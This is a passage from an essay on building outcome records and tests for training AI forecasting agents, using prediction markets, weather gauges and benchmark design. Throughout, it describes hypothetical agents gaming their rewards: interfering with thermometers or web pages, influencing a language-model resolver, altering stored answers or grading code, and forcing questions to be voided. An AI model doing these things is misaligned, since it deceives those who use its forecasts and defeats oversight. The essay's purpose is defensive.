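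This is an inference from experiments on code and harmful advice, none of which trained a forecaster. The educational-code result is a reason for some caution, because a legitimate request didn't fully prevent the misbehavior there. But unlike a correct reading of a contract, insecure code is dangerous whatever the reason for writing it.

The experiments are more relevant to an agent that earns rewards by opening pages it was told to avoid, or by influencing the outcome. Both are forbidden, much like faking a test result. A developer can allow rule-reading with an accurate instruction, such as "estimate the chance that the official ruling is Yes", without giving the agent permission to cheat. That instruction doesn't permit anything else that might raise the score.

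### A line drawn by use

Whether predicting the ruling is a fault depends first on what the buyer of the forecast needs. A company that has insured itself against a hot day with a New York temperature contract needs a forecast of the ruling, because the ruling determines the payment. A health department deciding whether to open cooling centers needs to know how hot it will get where people live, which may differ from the temperature in the ruling.

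A Kalshi market on the size of the Oscars audience shows how predicting the ruling can conflict with predicting the truth. Astral Codex Ten recounts that Kalshi settled the market on preliminary viewing figures that the *New York Times* published shortly after the ceremony. The next day, the newspaper reported that the real figures were higher. A bettor needed to predict the preliminary figures, but an advertiser would have wanted the real ones.

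Agents can resolve most of these conflicts by disclosing what they are predicting. For example, an agent can report a 70% chance of reaching 88°F and a 54% chance of a Yes ruling, and explain that the official station runs cool. Both buyers can then use the forecast. If the agent reports only 54%, the health department may mistake it for the chance of a hot day and leave the cooling centers closed.

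Interfering with the source is a fault whatever the buyer wants. If an agent warms a thermometer to make its forecast come true, a bettor who used the forecast might be delighted, but everyone else who relies on the reading would be worse off. Macey and Enriques likewise distinguish trading on better information from influencing the "occurrence, description, or settlement" of an event. They want exchanges to refuse contracts that create strong temptations to exert such influence, much as insurance law bars people from insuring a stranger's life.

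An agent can also manipulate the event itself and leave the record accurate. At the end of an earnings call, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, read out a list of words that people had been betting he or his colleagues would say. He later called it trolling, but he did say the words, so any ruling that counted them was correct. An agent with the same power could get a perfect score on such questions without any foresight. Influencing an event is fine if the forecast's buyer wants that, as when an employee works hard to ship a product on time, but not if the only purpose is to make a forecast come true.

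### Four tests on an imaginary river

Buyers can't apply this distinction unless they know what an agent is predicting. Four tests would help them find out, and an invented example shows how to read the results.

Suppose a town asks every week whether its river will reach 5 meters at the bridge. The ruling is based on an old gauge that takes a reading every six hours, so it misses some short peaks. When the river reaches 5 meters, the gauge records it 70% of the time, and it never records a false peak. Half the weeks are wet, with a 50% chance that the river reaches 5 meters, and half are dry, with a 10% chance. The chance of a Yes ruling is therefore 0.7 × 50% = 35% in a wet week and 0.7 × 10% = 7% in a dry one.

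#### Swap the source

The town tells the agent that a new gauge, which records continuously and catches every peak, will decide the question. Nothing else changes. In a wet week, three kinds of agent would give these answers:

| Agent | Old gauge | New gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the river and the gauges | 35% | 50% |
| Understands the river and ignores the gauges | 50% | 50% |
| Has learned how often the old gauge gives a Yes | 35% | 35% |

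The forecast should change here, because the chance of a Yes ruling has changed. An agent that stays at 35% has learned a habit that no longer applies. To test for the fault, the town should repeat the swap but ask how likely the river is to reach 5 meters, regardless of what any gauge records. That answer should stay at 50%. If it falls to 35% whenever the prompt mentions the old gauge, the agent is predicting the ruling when it was asked about the river.

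The contrastive-belief experiment by Højmark and colleagues is the closest test researchers have run. It changed what models believed about a grader's preferences in coding tasks, so it didn't test forecasting sources. The other three tests are proposals.

#### Give the agent the rules but no news

The town withholds the rain forecast, the river level and the date, so the agent has only the resolution rules and the old gauge's past rulings. It can't tell wet weeks from dry ones, so its best answer is the average across all weeks, 21%. The table shows the best expected Brier score for each combination of knowledge. In the table, an agent that doesn't know about the gauge's gaps forecasts the event rather than the ruling.

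| | Doesn't know the gauge | Knows the gauge |
|---|---|---|
| No news about the weather | 0.174 | 0.166 |
| News about the weather | 0.158 | 0.146 |

If an agent scores 0.146 in normal use and 0.166 in this test, the news improves its score by 0.020. If it scores 0.166 both times, the news isn't helping, and its whole performance comes from the gauge's record. A score well below 0.166 without news would suggest that the agent remembers the answers or has found them.

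The test needs a fair number of questions. With these figures, the gain of 0.020 would take about 120 weeks to reach twice its standard error.

#### Move the cut-off earlier

The agent makes the same forecasts using only information from before Friday, then Thursday, and so on back to Monday. If it relies on the weather, its scores should get gradually worse, because rain is harder to predict further ahead.

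A sudden drop in the score between two cut-off dates suggests that something relevant was published between them. Suppose Friday's material includes a reading that shows the river at 5 meters. The agent can answer 100% and get a perfect score of 0. With Thursday's cut-off, it goes back to 35% and scores (1 − 0.35)² = 0.42. The agent's advantage came from the later cut-off, but someone has to find the page and check whether the reading was legitimate news or a leak.

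If the scores don't change, the agent is probably relying on the gauge's record or on remembered answers. The town could find out which by testing the agent on questions that were settled after the model's training ended, since the gauge's record would still help with those but memory wouldn't.

#### Ask for both probabilities

The town asks for the chance that the river reaches 5 meters and the chance that the ruling is Yes, in separate conversations so that one answer doesn't influence the other. In a wet week, the right answers are 50% and 35%. An agent that answers 50% to both has predicted the river correctly but hasn't accounted for the gauge's effect on the ruling.

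An agent that answers 35% to both questions is harder to interpret. It may be predicting the ruling instead of the event, or it may underestimate how often the river reaches 5 meters and trust the gauge. The source swap helps distinguish these cases, because only the first agent should raise its estimate of the event when the new gauge takes over. With the new gauge's records, we can also measure how much the mistake worsens the agent's score. The river reaches 5 meters in half of all wet weeks, so answering 35% adds (0.50 − 0.35)² = 0.0225 to the expected Brier score for the event.

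The new gauge is a good check only if the agent hasn't trained on its records. Otherwise the agent could learn to predict the new gauge as it did the old one. It might also learn which pairs of answers the town's staff find believable, as the human simulator does. The staff should therefore check some weeks when the new gauge's records would surprise them.

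## How should the record of outcomes used for training be built?

The town can compare its two gauges only if someone saved the readings from both and recorded when each was published. A question and a Yes or No are enough to calculate a reward, but if the dataset stores nothing else, nobody can later find out whether an odd answer came from the event, the instrument or a correction.

The format that Arora and Malpani use for their replay test leaves out details needed to train a forecaster. For New York's high temperature on January 20, 2026, it stores 50,231 snapshots of the open orders, 8,044 trades, and a final Yes or No for each of six contracts. Those answers show which range the high fell in, but not the temperature itself, which version of the report it came from, or when the report came out. A trading replay doesn't need these details, and the format allows new fields.

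### One temperature question from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to train on the question of whether the official high in Central Park on Tuesday, July 14, 2026 will be greater than 87°F. The named source for the answer is the Weather Service's daily climate report. The entries below are invented, but the timetable resembles that of Kalshi's New York contract before the contract changed sources.

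| Entry | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Question and rules saved | Mon 10:00 AM | "Greater than 87°F", so 87 means No |
| Forecast cut-off | Mon 11:00 PM | The agent sees nothing published later |
| Measurement day begins | Tue 1:00 AM | |
| First revealing observation | Tue 2:52 PM | Hourly report shows 31.1°C, which is 88°F |
| Event | Tue 3:10 PM | Temperature peaks |
| Measurement day ends | Wed 12:59 AM | |
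| First publication | Wed 2:20 AM | Report gives 88°F; team saves a copy |
| Ruling | Wed 8:00 AM | Exchange rules Yes |
| Revision | Wed 3:30 PM | Weather Service finds a sensor fault and corrects the high to 87°F; team saves a second copy |
| Second source | Thu 9:00 AM | A university thermometer nearby peaked at 87°F |
| Team's answer about the event | A week later | No |

This record has two useful answers. The ruling was Yes, which is what a company holding the contract needed to predict. But the temperature probably never passed 87°F, so a model learning to forecast the weather should be trained on the answer No.

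If the team kept the answer in a single field and overwrote it on Wednesday afternoon, a 70% forecast would score 0.91 in that morning's training run and 0.51 in a rerun that evening. With the first answer gone, nobody could trace the difference to a faulty sensor.

The cut-off is at 11:00 PM on Monday because the measurement day starts two hours later. A cut-off at noon on Tuesday could be too late. The temperature usually peaks in the afternoon, but if a cold front arrives overnight, the day's high may already be public by 1:05 AM.

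The team also has to set the cut-off when it writes the question. If it instead counted back from when the answer became known, the cut-off could give the answer away, because only a Yes can be clear before the day is over.

The drawback of an early cut-off is that the agent never practises updating its forecast on the morning's readings. A team that wants to teach this can add a second version of the question with a noon cut-off. It should score the two versions separately, so that accuracy that comes from reading the temperature that morning isn't counted as forecasting skill.

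The team should save the whole page, because a number copied into a spreadsheet can lose important context. The Institute for the Study of War's Ukraine map, for example, now carries one note while edits are under way and another when the day's changes are final, according to its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025). Each saved copy should include the time of retrieval and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The team should save the agent's background reading in the same way, since date filters miss later edits to a page.

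Good records make mistakes traceable but don't prevent them. The choices below are meant to prevent them, and each has a drawback. No published experiment appears to compare forecasters trained on records built in these ways, so most of the evidence comes from markets and coding tests.

### Averaging over a window

If an answer depends on an average, one strange reading is less likely to decide it. Averaging has the best evidence of any choice here. Dai and colleagues found that late bitcoin orders stopped deciding Polymarket's five-minute contracts after the switch to 60-second averages.

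The averaging window has to be much longer than the interference to dilute it. The official daily high is based on five-minute averages, and deliberately warming the thermometer by 4°C for ten minutes can raise the highest of these by as much as 4°C. The same warming raises the average for that hour by only 4 × 10/60 = 0.67°C.

But averaging over an hour flattens real peaks along with false ones, so the team would be training on the average temperature of the hottest hour instead of the daily high.

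*Quants dive into FX fixing windows debate* quotes a researcher who raises another objection, warning that hedging becomes riskier for currency dealers when the official exchange rate is averaged over a longer period. A forecaster in training has nothing to hedge, so a team can ignore that risk.

Economists have studied how to combine readings when some of the people supplying them want to distort the result. *Robust benchmark design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2021) models a benchmark, which is a published figure, such as an interest rate, used to settle contracts. An administrator calculates it from the prices of actual trades. Some traders also hold contracts that depend on the benchmark, so they may accept a loss on a trade at a distorted price to gain more on those contracts. The administrator can't fine anyone and can only decide how much weight each trade gets.

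*How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (World Economic Forum, 2014) presents two economists' early results on how to weight trades in a benchmark. Larger trades should get more weight, and very small ones almost none, because small trades are cheap to distort. The weight should level off for large trades so that a bank with an unusually strong motive to distort the benchmark can't dominate it.

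Equal weights can make it profitable to manipulate a benchmark. Suppose a benchmark averages the prices of nine $1 million trades and one $1,000 trade, and a manipulator holds a $1 million contract tied to it. Overpaying by 5% on the small trade costs $50. With equal weights, this raises the benchmark by 0.5%, and the manipulator gains $5,000. With weights proportional to trade size, the gain is less than $6, so the manipulation loses money.

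A manipulator might respond by splitting one large trade into many small ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Duffie and Dworczak (2014) show that if the administrator can't detect or deter this, the best rule of the kind they consider is to weight each price by the volume traded.

Their most surprising finding is that an administrator shouldn't remove manipulation completely, even where that is possible. Weights that leave no incentive to manipulate make poor use of the honest trades, and the lost accuracy outweighs the benefit.

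Much of this applies to a team that combines several readings into one answer. Someone could easily warm a garden thermometer to change its reading, so the team should give it little weight, however precise it is. The team should also accept some risk of gaming if avoiding it would mean discarding most of its good data.

Duffie and Dworczak's point about costs applies less well to AI models. Their manipulator loses money on every distorted trade and stops when the loss exceeds the gain. A model rewarded with a Brier score loses no reward by interfering unless its developers subtract a penalty, so making interference expensive may not deter it. A training team also can't change how the Weather Service averages its readings, because it controls the formula only for questions it resolves itself.

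For those questions, the team has to choose between a mean and a median. *From Means to Medians* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) shows that the better choice depends on what makes manipulation difficult. Suppose five thermometers all read 87°F, and someone wants the combined figure to be 88°F.

- If reaching each thermometer costs $100 and heating it costs nothing, the mean is easy to move. Heating one thermometer by 5 degrees costs $100, while moving the median means reaching three thermometers, for $300.
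- If reaching them is free but heating one by d degrees costs $100 × d², the cheapest way to move the mean is to heat all five by one degree, for $500. Moving the median takes only three, for $300.

For real thermometers, getting to the station is probably harder than adding heat, which favours the median. When both difficulties matter, Hernando-Veciana recommends a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest readings before averaging. Readings that are harder to distort should get more weight.

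A reform can also make a measurement worse. *Benchmarking benchmarks* (Brugler, Khomyn and Putniņš, 2025) compares LIBOR, the interest-rate benchmarks that banks had manipulated, with the rates that replaced it. The replacements were less noisy in four currencies but considerably noisier in US dollars. The paper finds that drawing on a larger market and using a trimmed mean can reduce such noise.

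### A second independent source

A second source can expose a false reading in the first, as other temperature data did in Paris. This works less well when both sources make the same mistakes.

Suppose two sources each give the wrong Yes or No on 2% of questions. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on only 0.04% of questions, so comparing them reveals nearly all the errors. But if the second source copies the first on half the questions, both are wrong on about 1%, and comparing them misses about half of the first source's mistakes.

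It is easy to overlook that one source may have copied another. The Weather Company uses government observations in its own figures, so its agreement with the Weather Service isn't independent confirmation. Agreement between two news sites that quote the same agency isn't either. The team should trace each figure to an instrument or a witness. It can also check whether the second source repeated errors that the first has admitted.

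Even honest, accurate sources often disagree. In Dai and colleagues' bitcoin data, Binance's price implied the opposite outcome to Polymarket's ruling about 15% of the time. Neither had to be wrong, just as two accurate thermometers a mile apart will show different temperatures. The team needs to know how much its sources usually differ before it can recognise an unusual difference.

Finding and maintaining a second source for every question could double the work. Using a second source only for a random tenth of the questions and for any result close to a boundary would take less work. The team should keep the two groups separate when it estimates the error rate, since results close to a boundary probably contain more errors.

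### Waiting before the answer is final

Waiting before recording an outcome leaves time for errors in the source to be corrected. The false edit to the Ukraine map was gone by the next working day, so a team that waited 24 hours would have avoided it.

Other sources take much longer to correct their figures. The answer to whether US employment grew in June 2025 changed to No only with the second revision, two months after the first estimate, so a one-month wait would have missed the change. Because correction times vary, the team should set a separate wait for each source, long enough to have caught most of its past corrections.

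Waiting for corrections has almost no drawback if the team trains on old questions, because the corrections have already come out. When a model trains on questions that are still open, a one-week wait means that each reward is for a forecast that an older version of the model made. The team can still update the model every day, since new answers arrive daily, but if the model changes a lot during that week, the reward is a less useful guide to what the current version should do.

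Waiting can also make the record differ from the ruling that people traded on. In the Central Park example, the exchange paid Yes holders before the correction and didn't ask for the money back. A model meant to predict payments should train on that Yes, even though the reading was wrong.

### Voiding questions where the sources disagree

If two sources disagree about an outcome, the team can void the question by giving no reward for it. This avoids training the model on an answer that may be wrong. Voiding questions also changes which ones remain in the training set, an effect that is easy to miss.

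Most obviously, voiding questions on which the sources disagree makes the set easier. Suppose the high is far from the boundary in 900 of 1,000 temperature questions, and a model's average Brier score on these is 0.05. On the other 100, the high is close to the boundary and the model averages 0.25. If the sources disagree on 30 of the close ones and the team voids them, the same model's overall average improves from 0.070 to 0.064. This improvement is about three times the 0.002 lead that Afifi and colleagues reported over Claude Opus 4.5.

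Voiding can also teach the model a wrong probability. In wet weeks on the town's river, the old gauge records a peak 35% of the time and misses one 15% of the time, and the other 50% of weeks have no peak. The two gauges disagree only in the weeks with a missed peak. If the town voids them, the share of Yes answers among the rest is

35 / (35 + 50) = 41%.

A model trained on the remaining weeks learns to predict 41%, which is neither the chance that the river reaches 5 meters nor the chance that the old gauge records it. The town would do better to use the new gauge for questions about the river and the old gauge for questions about its own rulings.

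The team can take that option only if it knows which source is right. Otherwise, voiding the question may be the best choice, but the team should keep the question in the record with the reason for voiding it. The team should also report the model's score without the doubtful questions, with them counted as Yes, and with them counted as No, so that a buyer can see whether the model looks good only when those questions are left out.

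The decision to void a question should come before anyone sees the forecasts, because people tend to look harder for faults in a question that their model got wrong. An agent that can interfere with one of the sources could also exploit voiding by making the sources disagree whenever it expects to score badly.

### Using different sources for different questions

A model trained on readings from a single weather station can learn that station's quirks as if they were facts about the weather. Using many stations makes this harder. If the stations' errors differ, the learned patterns that help on all the questions are mostly those that help predict the weather itself.

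Suppose there is a 70% chance that a city reaches 88°F, and readings from three weather stations would resolve the question as Yes with probabilities of 54%, 70% and 77%. If the team picks a station at random and doesn't tell the model which one, the best forecast of the recorded outcome is the average, 67%. This is much closer to 70% than the 54% a model would learn from the first station alone. But if all the stations read too low, the average will be too low, and adding more stations with the same error won't help.

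Hiding the source has a drawback, because real questions usually name one and a model should learn to take it into account. A team could train on questions with and without the source, as long as each one indicates whether the source is known. When questions name the source, the model can still learn each source's habits even if the team uses many sources, but it will have fewer examples of each.

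The evidence for this choice is indirect. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) studies AI leaderboards that combine results from several test datasets. It measures a leaderboard's resistance to gaming by the smallest number of datasets a developer would have to train on to put its model first. The higher that number, the more work gaming takes and the easier it is to detect. The paper is about developers who deliberately train on the tests, whereas a forecaster can pick up a station's habits without anyone intending it. But in both cases, a shortcut that works on one source raises the score less when the score depends on many sources.

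### Leaving out outcomes the agent can influence

The safest way to stop an agent from causing an outcome is to avoid rewarding it for predicting that outcome. Similarly, eCFR's *Core Principle 3*, a US federal rule, allows an exchange to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation.

The regulator's guidance suggests what this involves. The CFTC's *Economic Requirements Interpretative Statement* says that an exchange may have to show that it complies both at the start and on an ongoing basis. InGame reports that, for prediction markets, CFTC staff also want an assessment of how reliable and objective each data source is. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* notes that the agency considers events controlled by one or a few people especially vulnerable.

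The rule against manipulable contracts is separate from the test of whether a contract is contrary to the public interest, which covers subjects such as war, terrorism and assassination. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reports that the CFTC approved a final rule on that test on December 4, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) explains that the June proposal required a contract to satisfy both the rule and the test.

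A legal standard doesn't guarantee that every listed contract is safe. Dai and colleagues argue that short contracts on asset prices raise the concern that the manipulation standard is meant to address.

*Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, by Macey and Enriques, argues that exchanges should be stricter. It calls a contract "corruption-prone" if its payoff depends on something that traders, or people under their influence, can materially affect, even if nobody proves that a trader intended to affect it. The danger is greater for narrower events because fewer people determine the outcome. One pitcher can decide whether the next pitch is a strike, while a baseball team's record over a season depends on dozens of people. Prosecutors have charged two major-league pitchers with rigging pitches for bettors.

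Macey and Enriques propose that exchanges normally refuse contracts on a person's own acts, a referee's discretionary calls, an individual's statements, or a compromised source. An exchange could still list such a contract with safeguards, such as independent verification or a ban on trading by the people involved. It could also list a contract whose value for hedging outweighs the risk. For example, they would allow contracts on the Federal Reserve's interest rates, even though a small committee decides them.

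They prefer refusing to list a contract to punishing traders afterwards, because refusing removes the temptation. One of their examples is George Santos, a former congressman who traded a Kalshi contract on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address. While trading, he posted misleading messages about his plans. The CFTC ordered him to give up $17,569.98, fined him $17,500 and banned him from trading for three years. The exchange could have prevented this by not listing the contract.

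This reasoning suits AI training well because developers may find it even harder to prove what a model intended than prosecutors do with a person, and they don't need to prove intent if the question isn't in the training set. Punishment suits AI training less well. Developers can reduce the reward when they catch a model interfering, but this might also teach it to interfere in ways they don't catch.

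Whether a question is corruption-prone depends on the agent. A question about the wording of a public web page is harmless for a model that can only read, but not for an agent that can edit the page. The team should therefore check each question against the agent's tools, accounts and contacts. If the agent has no legitimate need for a tool, removing the tool may be better than dropping the question.

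Old questions carry much less risk that an agent will influence the outcome, because it can't change what happened last year. An agent with access to the record could still alter it. Answers to old questions are also more likely to leak, and a team that switches to open questions to avoid leaks has to watch more closely for agents influencing outcomes.

Macey and Enriques think society loses little forecasting value when an exchange refuses a bet on the next pitch. A company may lose more by leaving questions about its own work out of the training record. It might want to know whether a product will ship on time, but an agent that helps build the product can affect the answer. The company could instead train the agent on similar projects at other companies, or on old projects that the agent never worked on. It can then ask the agent for forecasts about current projects without using the results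 as rewards.

### Keeping the ruling process out of reach

An agent should be able to read the resolution rules but not the stored answers, and it shouldn't be able to change the grading code. Similar restrictions on files and code removed most of the cheating in Thaman's coding tests. In a forecasting system, it is simplest to store the record under a separate account that the agent can't access and have the grading program return only a reward.

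Language-model resolvers need extra protection because an agent might influence what they read. If an agent can publish a web page and the resolver searches the web, the agent's own claims could become evidence for its forecast. The resolver should work from the saved copies of the named source, and it shouldn't receive the agent's forecast or explanation.

This separation makes the system harder to run, because an agent may notice a mistake in the record, such as a report for the wrong city, and have no way to correct it. The team can give the agent a form for reporting errors to a person, who checks the evidence without knowing which answer would help the agent. The same process should apply to errors that favour the agent, though the agent has less incentive to report those.

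### Checking a random sample by hand

The automatic checks cannot reveal a mistake that they all share, but a person who goes back to the original evidence might find it. In Bosse and colleagues' study, an expert who did this found wrong answers that several language models had accepted.

At that expert's pace of 13 minutes per question, checking 100 questions takes about 22 hours. If all 100 are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. Checking 300 takes 65 hours and, if all are correct, lowers that limit to about 1%.

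The sample of recorded answers that an expert checks has to be random. A team that checks only the questions its model got wrong will correct the errors in the record that lowered the model's score and leave those that raised it, which makes the model look better than it is. The expert should also decide each answer before looking at the recorded one, since it is easy to agree with an answer one has already seen.

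Rare problems need a separate sample. If 1% of the questions have results close to a boundary, a random sample of 100 will contain about one. The team could check another 50 chosen only from close results, but it shouldn't include them when estimating the overall error rate.

### Where a small team should start

A team with limited time should start with steps that take little work, protect most of its questions and are hard to add later. The strength of the evidence for a step also matters, but it doesn't determine the order by itself. Averaging, for example, comes near the end despite having the strongest evidence, because a team can use it only on questions whose formula it controls.

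1. Record the separate times, save full copies and every version of the value, and fix the cut-off in advance. El Lahib and colleagues measured how much leaked answers can improve a score. The case for the rest is reasoning, but a team can't go back and save a page that has already changed.
2. Keep the answers and the grading process away from the agent. This rests on measured results from coding tasks, and on reasoning that forecasting agents would exploit similar openings.
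3. Check 100 random questions by hand. Bosse and colleagues' audit shows that this finds errors. Nobody appears to have measured how much correcting them improves a trained forecaster.
4. For open questions, leave out any outcome that the agent can influence. The cases of manipulation by people are well documented, but applying the lesson to AI agents is reasoning.
5. Wait for corrections. Documented revisions show the need for this, while the right length of the wait is a judgment about each source. For old questions, this step is nearly free and could move up the list.
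6. Add a second source for a sample of questions and for close results. The bitcoin data provide a measured rate of disagreement between two sources, but the benefit for training is reasoning.
7. Use a variety of sources. This is reasoning, with only a loose parallel in the work on leaderboards.
8. Average over a window if the team writes the formula and someone could distort a single reading. Dai and colleagues measured the benefit in bitcoin markets.
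9. Void a question only when the team can't work out which source is right. The case for voiding is reasoning, and so is the case against doing it often, since the 41% in the river example comes from arithmetic on invented numbers.
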